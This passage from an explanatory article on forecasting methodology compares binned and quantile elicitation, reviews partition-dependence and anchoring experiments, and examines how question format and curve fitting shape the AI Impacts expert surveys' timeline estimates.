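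The questions in the experiment were also easier in some ways than most questions about AI. They concerned quantities with a published history, such as food price inflation, and resolved within a few months, so forecasters could look up last year's figures and extend them. Forecasters have no past figures to extend when they predict the date of a milestone that no system has reached. The respondents were members of the public. Researchers who use probability distributions at work might make fewer mistakes with quantiles, or might find bins just as easy. The results are good evidence that bins lose information about individual skill on short-run numerical questions, but weaker evidence about surveys that ask AI experts to forecast decades ahead.

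### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Epidemiologists had a more practical reason to abandon bins. The US flu forecasting contests had used them, which worked because seasonal flu stays within a familiar range. In 2020 the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths from many research groups, had to cover places and weeks with very different numbers. Bins that separate 10 deaths from 20 don't help where the choice is between 1,000 and 2,000. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains that under those conditions, and with forecasters short of time, it might not have been feasible to define a reasonable set of bins that everyone could use.

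Quantiles avoid the problem because the forecaster supplies the values. AI questions often need this flexibility. For example, if bins had been set around the first Remote Labor Index scores, the current best score would fall far into the top bin.

The Hub asked each team for 23 quantiles, at the 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%, 97.5% and 99% levels. These form a median and 11 ranges around it, and each range gets an interval score. If a range runs from l to u and should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, its score is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Marta's 90% range, 84 to 99, has a width of 15. If the dollar closes at 105, the range misses by 6 and scores 15 + 20 × 6 = 135. The interval score is the sum of the quantile losses at the two ends of the range, multiplied by 2/α. Marta's losses at the 5% and 95% levels are 1.05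 and 5.7, and 20 times their sum is also 135.

The weighted interval score combines all 11 ranges with the error of the median, and equals twice the average quantile loss over the 23 levels. In our flat example it is 14.7, below the CRPS of 16.6, because the 23 levels are packed more closely near the two ends than in the middle, and the losses there are small when the outcome is well inside the forecast. With all 99 whole percentiles, the score is 16.8. Bracher and colleagues found that the difference between the weighted interval score and the CRPS hardly matters for ranking. When they converted the flu forecasts of 26 models to quantiles, the two scores agreed almost perfectly.

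The interval form also shows why a forecast did badly, because the score splits into the widths of the ranges and the penalties for outcomes above or below them. Two flu models gave one-week forecasts with ranges of similar width, but one was off by an average of 0.25 percentage points and the other by 0.35, because the second had larger penalties for outcomes outside its ranges.

The log score often disagreed with these rankings. Two of the 26 models had good medians but tails that were too thin, which made their log scores exceptionally poor but barely hurt their interval scores. In another example from Bracher and colleagues, one forecast has a mean of 60 cases, another has a mean of 80 and less spread, and the outcome is 190. The first gets a slightly better log score (−9.37 against −9.69) because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second gets a better weighted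 interval score (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its quantiles were closer to the outcome. A hospital planning for the 95% quantile would have prepared 118 beds with the first forecast and 128 with the second. Neither is close to 190, but the second forecast is more useful.

The flu contests had tried to make the log score less harsh. Until the 2018/19 season they also counted the probability in bins near the correct one, and they limited the worst score to −10. Bracher and colleagues point out that each change makes the rule improper.

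The Hub could not have used the log score anyway, because quantiles don't give the probability density at the outcome. An analyst could estimate the density between two quantiles by interpolation, but beyond the outermost ones the estimate would depend on the assumed shape of the tail. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated and forecasts for 50 states, on average one outcome a week will fall outside its 98% range. With Zhu and colleagues' five levels, one outcome in ten would fall outside the outermost quantiles.

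## Experiments that split, merged or moved the bins

The choice of bin edges changes people's answers, as it did when four bins replaced Ruth's top one. Psychologists call this partition dependence. They measure it by asking two groups of people the same question with different bins. If the groups are large and randomly assigned, any sizeable difference between their answers comes from the bins.

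### Equal shares and belief

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, ran five studies of the effect. For both separate events and continuous quantities, people's answers were always too close to an even split across the bins on the form. They propose that people start with an "ignorance prior", which gives every bin the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know.

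Psychologists had seen something similar in the 1970s with fault trees, diagrams that list the possible causes of a breakdown. When an experimenter leaves causes off the diagram, people give too little probability to the catch-all category that absorbs them. Earlier researchers thought this happened because people overlooked causes they couldn't see, misunderstood what the categories covered, or tried to guess what the experimenter wanted. Fox and Clemen concluded that these explanations could not fully account for what they found in their own experiments.

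Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, turned the idea into a model, in which a judged probability is a mixture of an equal share and the person's belief. On a form with n bins, someone who believes that a bin has probability b writes down

w × 1/n + (1 − w) × b

where w is the weight on equal shares. If w is 0, the form has no effect. If w is 1, the person gives every bin the same probability.

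A question asks what year an AI milestone will arrive. Nora believes there is a 20% chance that it will come after 2040, and her w is 30%. One form has four bins, the last being "after 2040". The other splits that bin into three.

| Bin | Nora's belief | Answer on the four-bin form | Answer on the six-bin form |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 20% | 21.5% | 19% |
| 2031–2035 | 30% | 28.5% | 26% |
| 2036–2040 | 30% | 28.5% | 26% |
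| After 2040 | 20% | 21.5% | 29% (total of the three bins below) |
| 2041–2060 | 10% | | 12% |
| 2061–2100 | 6% | | 9.2% |
| After 2100 | 4% | | 7.8% |

Splitting the bin raises Nora's probability of a date after 2040 from 21.5% to 29%. If an analyst draws straight lines between the bin edges, her median moves by only a year, from the end of 2035 to late 2036, but her 75% quantile moves from 2040 to 2047.

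The questioner could also use the model to correct Nora's answers. Suppose the questioner asks her separate yes-or-no questions instead. Each has two possible answers, so the equal share is always one half, and it adds the same w/2, or 15 points, to each answer. She gives 29% for "by 2030" and 50% for "by 2035". Subtracting one from the other cancels the added 15 points and leaves 21. But when the questioner asks directly about 2031–2035, she says 36%. The gap between 36 and 21 is w/2, so w is 30%, and dividing 21 by 1 − w, or 0.7, recovers her belief of 30%.

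The cancellation relies on a property that Clemen and Ulu call interior additivity. Their experiments support the model, and they report preliminary evidence that a correction based on this property reduces partition dependence.

### Knowledge and money

If people use equal shares to make up for missing information, those who know more should rely on them less. Fox and Clemen found this in two of their studies. But the effect still appeared in another of their studies, which tested top experts in decision analysis, a field whose practitioners elicit probabilities for a living.

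*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a psychological model of how people judge probabilities, gives a more detailed account of why knowledge matters. In this model, a person imagines possible outcomes, counts how many fall in each bin, and adds the same small amount to every bin. Suppose that amount equals one imagined outcome. Someone who imagines six outcomes on a four-bin form then has a total count of ten, four of which are additions, so the weight on equal shares is 40%. For someone who imagines 36 outcomes, the weight is only 10%. The weight also grows with the number of bins, because each new bin adds to the count.

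The effect also seems to vary with the subject. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four studies that Fox and Rottenstreich had published in 2003, this time with 603 Americans. The studies varied the wording of the question and used no bins. In one, people judged either whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, or whether the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The median probability that it would not be Sunday was 72% with the two-way wording and 85% with the seven-way wording. On a question about a job applicant, where people had part of a recommendation letter, the median probability of no offer was 30% with a two-way wording and 50% with a ten-way one.

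Three of the four studies replicated, mostly with smaller effects than in 2003. The exceptions were about the stock market, where wording made no clear difference to people's estimates of the chance that IBM would rise the most that day among the 30 Dow Jones companies, or to whether they chose a possible $50 that depended on IBM over a guaranteed $10.

Traders in prediction markets have shown the effect strongly, although Ding and Feldman suggest that financial judgments may work differently. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) looked for it in four sets of data in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*. In the laboratory experiment, 192 people traded claims on financial, sports and weather quantities, according to a summary by The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters. The price of a claim served as the market's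 probability. The researchers divided the range of each quantity into four intervals, then merged the lowest two for one trading group and the highest two for the other, so each group had three claims to trade.

One of the quantities was the temperature in Münster. Traders with separate claims on 20–23.9°C and on 24°C or more priced them at 0.354 and 0.496, a total of 0.85. Traders with a single claim on 20°C or more priced it at 0.707. On average, splitting a claim raised its total price by 0.267 for financial quantities, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather.

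Traders who knew nothing and priced all three claims equally would have produced a gap of 0.333, because the split claims would have taken two of the three equal shares instead of one. Measured against that gap, equal shares had a weight of about 80% in the financial markets and 45% in the weather markets. Ding and Feldman's participants had to infer the categories from a phrase, whereas the traders saw them as separate claims to buy. That difference could explain why finance showed no effect in Ding and Feldman's study but the largest effect in the markets.

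In a second experiment, 456 people spent several weeks betting on how many games basketball teams would win in the NBA playoffs and how many goals football teams would score in the World Cup. In an example from Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, one group could bet on the Miami Heat winning 4–7 games and on 8–11, while another could only bet on 4–11. Participants' own probability estimates for split ranges added up to more than the estimates for merged ones, by a median of 0.20 for basketball and 0.15 for football.

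The groups in these experiments could not trade with each other, so nobody could buy the cheap merged claim and sell the expensive pieces. Sonnemann and colleagues also found prices pulled towards equal probabilities in 153 markets that Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs had run on economic statistics, where professional traders might have been expected to remove the bias. Those prices still predicted the statistics adequately. In data covering 6.3 million starts, racing bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses ran. Nobody had assigned the bins or the field sizes at random, so each of these patterns could have other explanations. Sonnemann and colleagues argue that no single alternative can explain all four sets of data.

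Manifold's market on the Remote Labor Index is a good place to look for the same bias, because four of its nine bins were for scores of 50% or more. If the weight on equal shares were 30%, those four bins would get 13% of the probability even if every trader thought such scores impossible. The weight can't have been much above half, because the traders put 6% on the lowest bin, which is just over half of an equal share (11%).

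### Moving and stretching an inflation scale

The New York Fed's monthly consumer survey asks people for the probability that inflation over the next year will fall in each of ten bins. The edges are −12%, −8%, −4%, −2%, 0%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 12%, and both end bins are open-ended. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, tested this form against 12 altered versions in December 2021, when US prices were 7.2% higher than a year earlier. They surveyed 1,301 Americans, about 100 for each version.

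Four versions moved every bin edge up or down by the same amount. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of a respondent's own distribution, averaged over respondents.

| Closed bins run from | Average forecast | Average spread | Probability of falling prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| −24% to 0% | −0.32% | 3.78 | 35.7% |
| −16% to 8% | 4.31% | 3.30 | 18.4% |
| −12% to 12% (original) | 5.56% | 3.08 | 9.3% |
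| −8% to 16% | 6.59% | 3.38 | 5.9% |
| 0% to 24% | 8.15% | 3.54 | 3.0% |

The average forecast ranged over more than eight percentage points, although everyone was forecasting the same economy in the same three days. The figure of −0.32% depends partly on how wide the analysts assumed the open-ended bin to be. On that form, "0% or higher" was a single bin, and Becker and colleagues started by assuming that an open bin was twice as wide as its neighbour, which here would end it at 8%. The probabilities of falling prices in the last column don't depend on any such assumption. People who saw the lowest scale gave falling prices almost four times as much probability as people who saw the original.

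Four other versions multiplied every edge by the same number, which made all the closed bins narrower or wider. Here "disagreement" is the standard deviation of the respondents' average forecasts.

| Closed bins run from | Average forecast | Average spread | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3% to 3% | 2.61% | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| −6% to 6% | 4.55% | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| −12% to 12% (original) | 5.56% | 3.08 | 3.48 |
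| −24% to 24% | 6.23% | 6.08 | 6.34 |
| −48% to 48% | 10.98% | 8.85 | 11.55 |

Doubling the width of the bins doubled people's apparent uncertainty. Someone who expects inflation between 0% and 8% needs three bins on the original form, two on the form with double-width bins and one on the widest. But respondents used about six bins on average whatever the width, so wider bins produced wider forecasts. The low spread on the narrowest scale is partly an artefact, because anyone who expected 7% inflation could only choose "3% or more". Still, people who saw that scale put a 26% probability on inflation between −2% and 2%, twice as much as people who saw the original.

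The remaining versions kept the scale running from −12% to 12% and changed only the number of bins near the middle.

| Form | Range compared | Bins covering the range | Probability on the range | Implied weight on equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bins | −2% to 2% | 4 instead of 2 | 17.3%, up from 13.0% | 32% |
| 8 bins | −4% to 4% | 2 instead of 4 | 26.6%, down from 34.5% | 53% |
| 6 bins | −8% to 8% | 2 instead of 6 | 58.9%, down from 68.5% | 36% |

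The weights in the last column come from applying Clemen and Ulu's formula to the group averages. For example, equal shares would give 20% to the range from −2% to 2% on the original form, which has two of the ten bins there, and 33% on the 12-bin form. The probability people put in that range rose by 4.3 points, which is 32% of the 13-point difference. The groups were small, so the weights are rough, and the increase on the 12-bin form was borderline statistically significant.

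The averages of the forecasts hardly changed in these versions, but the shape of the distribution can be misleading. The New York Fed's bins are narrowest around zero, and Becker and colleagues argue that the extra bins there attract probability and make people look more confident than they are that inflation will stay low.

Germany's central bank ran two of the altered versions in its household survey in June 2022, with 4,094 usable responses. Moving the scale up by four points roughly halved the probability respondents gave to falling prices, from 7.1% to 3.7%, and raised the average forecast from 6.63% to 7.22%. A 14-bin version, with more bins near zero, raised the probability of inflation between −2% and 2% by a factor of 1.54, compared with 1.57 in the United States. The German groups were more than ten times as large as the American ones, so chance is unlikely to explain either result.

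Becker and colleagues found little evidence that people with more education, more financial literacy or knowledge of the Fed's inflation target were less affected by changes to the bins, although groups of 100 are too small to detect modest differences. They also cite a 2022 study of professional forecasters by Glas and Hartmann. When the survey halved the width of its bins, the forecasters used only slightly more of them, and their apparent uncertainty dropped noticeably.

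*On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations* (Boctor, Coibion and colleagues, 2024) compared bins with scenarios, in which respondents attach probabilities to a few possible outcomes instead of to a fixed list of ranges. The same American households answered in both formats, so differences between people can't explain the results. The two formats produced different distributions for inflation and, to a lesser extent, for unemployment. Boctor and colleagues attribute an important part of the inflation gap to priming by the bins. The size of the inflation gap varied systematically with respondents' social and demographic characteristics.

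### Sliders, printed numbers and point predictions

Other parts of a form besides the bins can also shift answers. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* collected forecasts of the results of three development economics studies that a journal had accepted in advance. It randomly varied four features: the size of the reference values, the units, whether people typed a number or moved a slider, and how far the slider extended. The forecasts were generally robust to these changes, but people with a wider slider gave higher forecasts.

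Extending the slider raised forecasts throughout the distribution. If the narrow slider had simply kept people from entering the high numbers they wanted, only the highest forecasts would have changed. On Metaculus, a high upper limit on a benchmark question may therefore raise even forecasts well below the limit.

In *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (2024), Holm, Samahita and colleagues tested how seeing a single number affects a whole distribution. They asked 732 American participants to estimate the price of a double room in a four-star hotel in Rome on a particular Saturday. Most first had to say whether the average price was above or below a figure, $134 for some and $546 for others. Participants then either gave the average price directly or drew a distribution on a chart with 16 bins of $50 each, from $0 to $799.

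| | Average price given directly | Average of the drawn distribution |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing $134 | $292 | $339 |
| After seeing $546 | $481 | $418 |
| Difference | $189 | $80 |

The anchoring effect was less than half as large for people who drew distributions. Holm and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that drawing takes more thought and that a distribution is less like the printed number than a single estimate is.

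The chart itself may also have shrunk the gap. The middle of its scale is about $400, and in both groups the drawn distributions were closer to $400 than the direct answers were. A pull towards the middle would raise the low group's estimates and lower the high group's without making people more accurate. The true average was $279.50, so the people who saw $134 were further from it when they drew a distribution. People who drew a distribution without seeing any figure averaged $363, also well above the true average.

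Both printed numbers narrowed people's distributions as well as affecting the average. The standard deviation was $141 after the low figure and $134 after the high one, compared with $151 without a figure. The high figure also removed most of the distributions' right skew. Printing last year's benchmark score beside a survey question may therefore make forecasts more confident as well as closer to that score.

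*Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2020) replaced the bins with several single-number predictions, each with a different penalty for guessing too high and too low. Someone predicting how many days a project will take would say 12 if guessing too low carried the larger penalty, and 8 if guessing too high did. With penalties like those of the quantile loss, the best predictions are the person's quantiles, and the person doesn't need to know what a quantile is. A smaller penalty gave a better chance of winning a fixed prize, so that people had the same incentive to be honest whether they disliked risk or enjoyed it.

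In Eyting and Schmidt's laboratory experiment, people who gave point predictions finished faster than people who filled in bins, found the task easier and made later decisions that matched their answers better. Neither method was better on every measure. Point predictions were more accurate when participants had received different information and so held different beliefs. Extra information also improved the point predictions more than the bin answers, and Eyting and Schmidt suspect that people who filled in bins stayed too close to the bin edges on the form to use the information fully. In a separate experiment, the position and length of the bins strongly affected the mean and spread of people's answers.

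### Hints, even spreading and avoided ends

There are three main explanations for why bins change answers. People may treat the bins as a hint, assuming the questioner knows which values are plausible. They may spread probability evenly over the bins because they haven't worked out anything better. Or they may avoid the ends of any scale they are given.

If the bins work as a hint, they should change what people believe, and so change their later answers. Becker and colleagues tested this by asking respondents, straight after the bins, whether prices would rise or fall and what their single best forecast was. Neither answer differed significantly between the shifted forms and the original. On each shifted form, between 93 and 95 of the 98 or 99 respondents said that prices would rise. This includes the form with the lowest scale, where respondents had just given a 36% probability to falling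 prices.

This is strong evidence against a lasting change in belief, but people could have used the scale as a hint on one question and ignored it on the next. Becker and colleagues see some support for the hint explanation because moving the scale down by 12 points changed the average forecast by −5.88 points, while moving it up by 12 changed it by only +2.59. A fixed bias should work equally in both directions, while people who combine a hint with prior knowledge could respond unequally. But the lowest scale put all positive inflation into one bin, which distorts its average. The probability of falling prices also started at 9.3%, so it could not drop by more than 9.3 points.

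Research on anchoring better supports the hint explanation. Holm and colleagues cite a review by Li and co-authors, which found that anchors tend to have smaller effects when people know the anchors are random. Participants in the inflation experiment did not know that their scale had been chosen at random.

A tendency to spread probability evenly across bins best explains what happens when the questioner splits one. Becker and colleagues' split and merged forms kept the ends of the scale in the same place, so a reluctance to use the end bins can't explain the changes. It can't explain the results from the stretched scales either. On the widest one, the middle two bins covered −8% to 8%, and respondents put only 53% of their probability there, compared with 68% for the same range on the original form. People avoiding the end bins would have shifted probability towards the middle.

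But even spreading over all ten bins can't explain the results from the shifted scales. Five of the original ten bins were for falling prices, so a weight of one third on equal shares would have put at least 17% on falling prices, and respondents put only 9.3% there. Moving the scale down by 12 points raised the probability of falling prices so much that the formula would need a weight of 66%. Respondents seem to have spread their probability over the six or so bins they took seriously, and which bins those were depended on the scale's position.

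The results on the lowest scale fit well with the idea that people avoid the end bins. Nearly everyone expected inflation, so an honest answer would have put almost everything in the last bin, but people put a third of it elsewhere. They could also have given this answer because they took the scale as a hint. Telling half the respondents that a computer had chosen the scale at random would help to separate the two explanations, because they would have no reason to take a random scale as a hint, but it would still have end bins.

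### Fitting the form to the respondent

Becker and colleagues propose asking each respondent for a single forecast first, then centring the bins on it, as Turkey's central bank already does in its survey of expectations. If respondents are drawn to the middle of the scale, they will then be drawn to their own forecast.

Centring the bins is not enough, because people used about six bins whatever their width. If everyone gets bins two points wide, a respondent who is very sure and one who is very unsure will both tend to fill a range of about 12 points. To avoid this, the questioner also has to ask each respondent for the lowest and highest values that seem possible, and set the bin width from those. Dominitz and Manski did so in a 1997 survey of household income, but they warned against treating the two answers as a true minimum and maximum. Decades of quantile studies have found that people's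 ranges are usually too narrow, so the scale needs bins beyond both ends of the range to let respondents correct the mistake.

Suppose Nora's survey had asked for her earliest and latest plausible dates for the milestone, and she had answered 2028 and 2050. The form could then offer two-year bins over that range, one open-ended bin before 2028, and at least two bins after 2050, so that "after 2100 or never" stays separate. Nora would still put some extra probability in the last bins. But everyone would see the same number of late bins, and hers would start at a date she chose rather than one the questioner chose.

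Eyting and Schmidt object that individual scales can themselves influence answers and make it harder to compare people. If two respondents give different probabilities to a date after 2040, the difference may come from their beliefs or from the scales on their forms. Point predictions avoid this because the form shows no values. Quantile questions avoid it too, but they confused some respondents in the experiment that compared the two formats.

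Asking people for a probability range instead of a single number does not help much. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people gave a lower and an upper probability, and their answers still depended on how the question divided the outcomes. When the wording suggested the wrong division, some people widened their range to cover the answers suggested by both the right and the wrong division.

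If everyone has to use the same bins, equal widths are safer than narrow bins in the middle. On the forms that Becker and colleagues tested, 112 of the 1,279 usable responses had a single peak in the probabilities assigned to the bins, but two peaks once the analysts adjusted for bin width. One respondent put 10%, 15%, 45% and 30% on the top four bins of the original form. The 10% bin was two points wide and the 15% bin was four, so the probability per point falls and then rises again, which the respondent probably didn't intend.

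Bins of equal width are still a problem in surveys that run for years, because the quantity being forecast can move outside the range the bins were designed for. By March 2022, respondents to the New York Fed's survey were putting more than a fifth of their probability in the top open-ended bin, compared with less than 7% between 2017 and 2019. The Philadelphia Fed has repeatedly added and removed bins in its survey of professional forecasters, and each change makes the new answers hard to compare with the old. Becker and colleagues suggest using both the old and new forms for a while, with respondents divided between them, to measure the effect of the change.

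Surveys can misstate changes from year to year even when the bins stay fixed. If a benchmark question has a scale centred on 40%, and respondents' answers move 30% of the way from their belief to the centre, respondents who believe the score will be 20% report 26%. If they believe 40% the following year, they report 40%, so the survey shows a rise of 14 points when their belief has risen by 20.

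## The AI Impacts surveys: fixed years against fixed probabilities

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers about when machines will outperform people. For each milestone, respondents give three points on a CDF instead of assigning probabilities to bins or drawing a curve. The analysts then fill in the rest of the distribution. The published dates depend a good deal on how the form asks for those points and how the analysts use them.

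Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first round with three collaborators, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the next two rounds, which had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. All of these respondents had published at a leading AI conference or journal in the previous year. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, offered them $50, and got answers from about 15%. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* reports the fourth round, from 2024. The most detailed study of the question formats uses the 2023 data.

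### The same question in two formats

AI Impacts asks every timing question in two formats and randomly assigns each respondent to one of them. Respondents keep the same format throughout the survey to reduce confusion, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. In the fixed-years framing, respondents give the probability that AI will have reached the milestone by each of three horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years from the survey. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they give the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The fixed-years framing is a small case of fixed-bin elicitation, with the horizons as bin edges, and the fixed-probabilities framing is quantile elicitation with three quantiles.

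The main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and judge whether the machines could exist, even if nobody would use them. In 2023, 1,714 people forecast this milestone. Those given fixed years forecast its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the raw answers. The table shows the median answer in each format.

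| Years after the 2023 survey | Respondents asked for years | Respondents asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | |
| 10 | | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | |

The median respondent who was given fixed probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point 20 years away, while the median respondent who was given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40. Because AI Impacts assigned the two formats at random to large groups, the gap must come almost entirely from the format. It remained when Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, with a 50% chance after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities half and after 34 years in the fixed-years half.

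The effect appears across the survey, and it also appeared in 2016 and 2022. On when machines could replace retail salespeople, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043. Only about 15% of fixed-probabilities respondents put the 50% point later than 2043.

It isn't clear why respondents give earlier dates when asked for years than when asked for probabilities. Quantile questions tend to produce ranges that are too narrow, but narrowness alone would have made the 10% point later than in the fixed-years format, and it was earlier (5 years against 10). A pull towards equal shares, which distorts answers given in bins, can't explain the gap either. Three horizons make four bins, so the pull would move the fixed-years answers towards 25%, 50% and 75%, but the medians were lower at every horizon (10%, 30% and 50%). The horizons could have worked as a hint, since someone who reads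 "40 years" may take it for a reasonable time to wait. AI Impacts could test this by giving some fixed-years respondents horizons of 5, 10 and 20 years.

### Which format is more accurate

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, say they do not know whether one framing is more accurate than the other. They weight the two equally, which combines 17 and 34 years into the published 24 years, or 2047.

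The experiments by Abbas and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues favoured different formats, and neither result transfers easily to a milestone decades away.

The survey also asks about 39 tasks narrower than human-level AI, such as building a payment processing website from scratch or folding laundry, and these could be used to test the two formats. In 2023 respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Once AI has done enough of them, an analyst could score the two halves of the sample separately. But the survey counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. A lab may have had that ability long before anyone demonstrates the task in public, so a demonstration shows only the latest date by which the task became feasible. The analyst would also have to wait for the slow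 tasks, because scoring only those that AI has already done would favour whichever format gives earlier dates.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for the task milestone moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. This shift drew attention to the 2023 round, but it is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two halves of the 2023 sample, which answered in different formats. The shift is still credible because AI Impacts used both formats in both years. When Grace and colleagues compared only people who had answered in the fixed-probabilities format, the shift remained and was statistically significant (p = 0.0001). Even the half of the 2023 sample that gave later dates expected the milestone in 34 years, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample. The survey is therefore much stronger evidence of a shift in researchers' expectations toward earlier dates than of any particular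 date.

### Every task and every occupation

The 2023 survey also asked 774 people about "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the published 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

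| Round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

This gap is a wording effect, separate from the format effect, and it appears in both formats. In 2023, among people asked to name years, the median 50% point was 20 years away for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among people asked to name probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

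Grace and colleagues don't know why forecasts for the task and occupation questions differ. Only the task question asked respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. The occupation question came after a series of others, in which respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases one by one could push the final date back. In the preprint, the team adds two possibilities that came up when they tested the questions. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may take the occupation question to be about when employers will use the machines, despite the instructions on the form.

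The surveyed researchers also estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending each person's answer at a constant pace gives a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for tasks and far below the 93 for occupations. But each answer covers only the respondent's own area, so this estimate is weak evidence about when the last occupation will be automated.

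### Fitting a curve to three points

To combine the two formats, or to read off a year the form didn't mention, the analysts need a complete CDF for every respondent. AI Impacts fitted a Gamma distribution to each person's three points, a shape that *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* later dropped because it generally can't match all three.

Suppose Tessa gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 150. She thinks it will probably come soon, but that if it doesn't, something must be badly wrong and the wait could be very long. The Gamma curve through her first two points reaches 90% after only 35 years. It gives less than a one-in-a-billion chance that the milestone takes more than 150 years, while Tessa gives one in ten. The Gamma curve through her last two points reaches 10% about four months after the survey instead of ten years after it.

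The fitting rule decides which of her answers to sacrifice. AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest squared error. If p is the respondent's probability at a point and q is the curve's, the squared error is

Σ (p − q)²

with the sum running over the three points. Probabilities stop at 100%, so a curve that is too high at the 90% point can be off by at most 10 percentage points, and the squared error there can't exceed 0.01. The same limit applies to a curve that is too low at the 10% point. A miss at the 50% point can cost 25 times as much. The cheapest curve therefore often matches two points and ignores one of the outer ones, and Adamczewski found exactly this among the worst fits. The point that the curve ignored was always the 10% or the 90% point, never the 50% one.

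One real respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. In odds, 9 to 1 had become about 7,000 to 1, a distortion of 777 times. Adamczewski argues for fitting by the log loss instead,

−Σ [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

which grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1 while p doesn't. Squared error charges this respondent's curve about 0.01 for the miss, the same as for giving 60% at the 50% point. Under the log loss, missing the 90% point adds 0.56 to the minimum possible loss, and missing the 50% point by 10 percentage points adds 0.02. This is the choice between the Brier score and the log score in another setting.

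Fitting by the log loss removes the worst distortions, but the Gamma curve still can't match all three points. Adamczewski therefore replaced it with "flexible" curves of his own, which pass smoothly through any number of points. The exact method for producing them is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves and the rest of his code. He also tried other standard shapes, including the Weibull and a three-parameter generalisation of the Gamma, but as far as he could tell, they can't match every set of three points either.

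None of this made much difference to the combined forecast. Most individual fits were acceptable to begin with, and averaging dilutes the errors in the rest. Adamczewski informally estimates that squared error produced extremely poor fits for somewhat more than 15% of respondents. If 15% of the curves were 10 percentage points too high at some date, the average would be only 1.5 points too high, and errors in the other direction would cancel part of that. Adamczewski says he still doesn't fully understand why the effect on the aggregate is so small, since several of the errors lean in a consistent direction. For anyone who wants to score or quote the one respondent whose odds were distorted by a factor of 777, the error matters a great deal.

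### Averaging the curves or taking the middle one

The method of combining the curves mattered far more. AI Impacts averages the respondents' probabilities at each year. This is equivalent to picking a respondent at random and using their forecast, so disagreement between respondents becomes uncertainty in the combined curve. Adamczewski took the median probability at each year instead. For dates he had to use the median, because the largest answers can dominate an average of years. Conveniently, taking the median probability at each year gives the same curve as taking the median year at each probability.

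The raw fixed-years answers show the difference before anyone fits a curve.

| Horizon | Tasks, mean | Tasks, median | Occupations, mean | Occupations, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18.3% | 10% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 20 years | 34.7% | 30% | 12.3% | 2% |
| 40 years | 54.6% | 50% | | |
| 50 years | | | 24.7% | 10% |

At short horizons most people give low probabilities and a few give high ones, which pull the mean above the median. At distant dates most people are nearly certain that the milestone will have arrived, and a sceptical minority pulls the mean below the median. If a quarter of respondents give almost no chance to any date before 2500, the mean cannot reach 80% before then, however sure everyone else is. The median does not depend on how low that quarter's answers are. Adamczewski found that the median curve started below the mean and ended above it for every milestone he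 plotted.

On the occupation question, the fitted curves for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, with few in between. When a sample is split this way, the median can jump from low to high within a few decades because a few people in the middle move from one cluster to the other. The mean rises slowly and stays in a range of probabilities that hardly any individual holds.

### A single estimate for tasks and occupations

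Adamczewski also merged the two milestones, which he treats as two wordings of one question, as Grace and colleagues partly do. He argues that publishing separate dates lets readers pick the one that suits them. He pooled the answers, resampling the smaller occupation group so that each wording had equal weight, and used the flexible curves and the median. The table compares his estimate with his rerun of the earlier method. The rerun puts the 50% date for occupations at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

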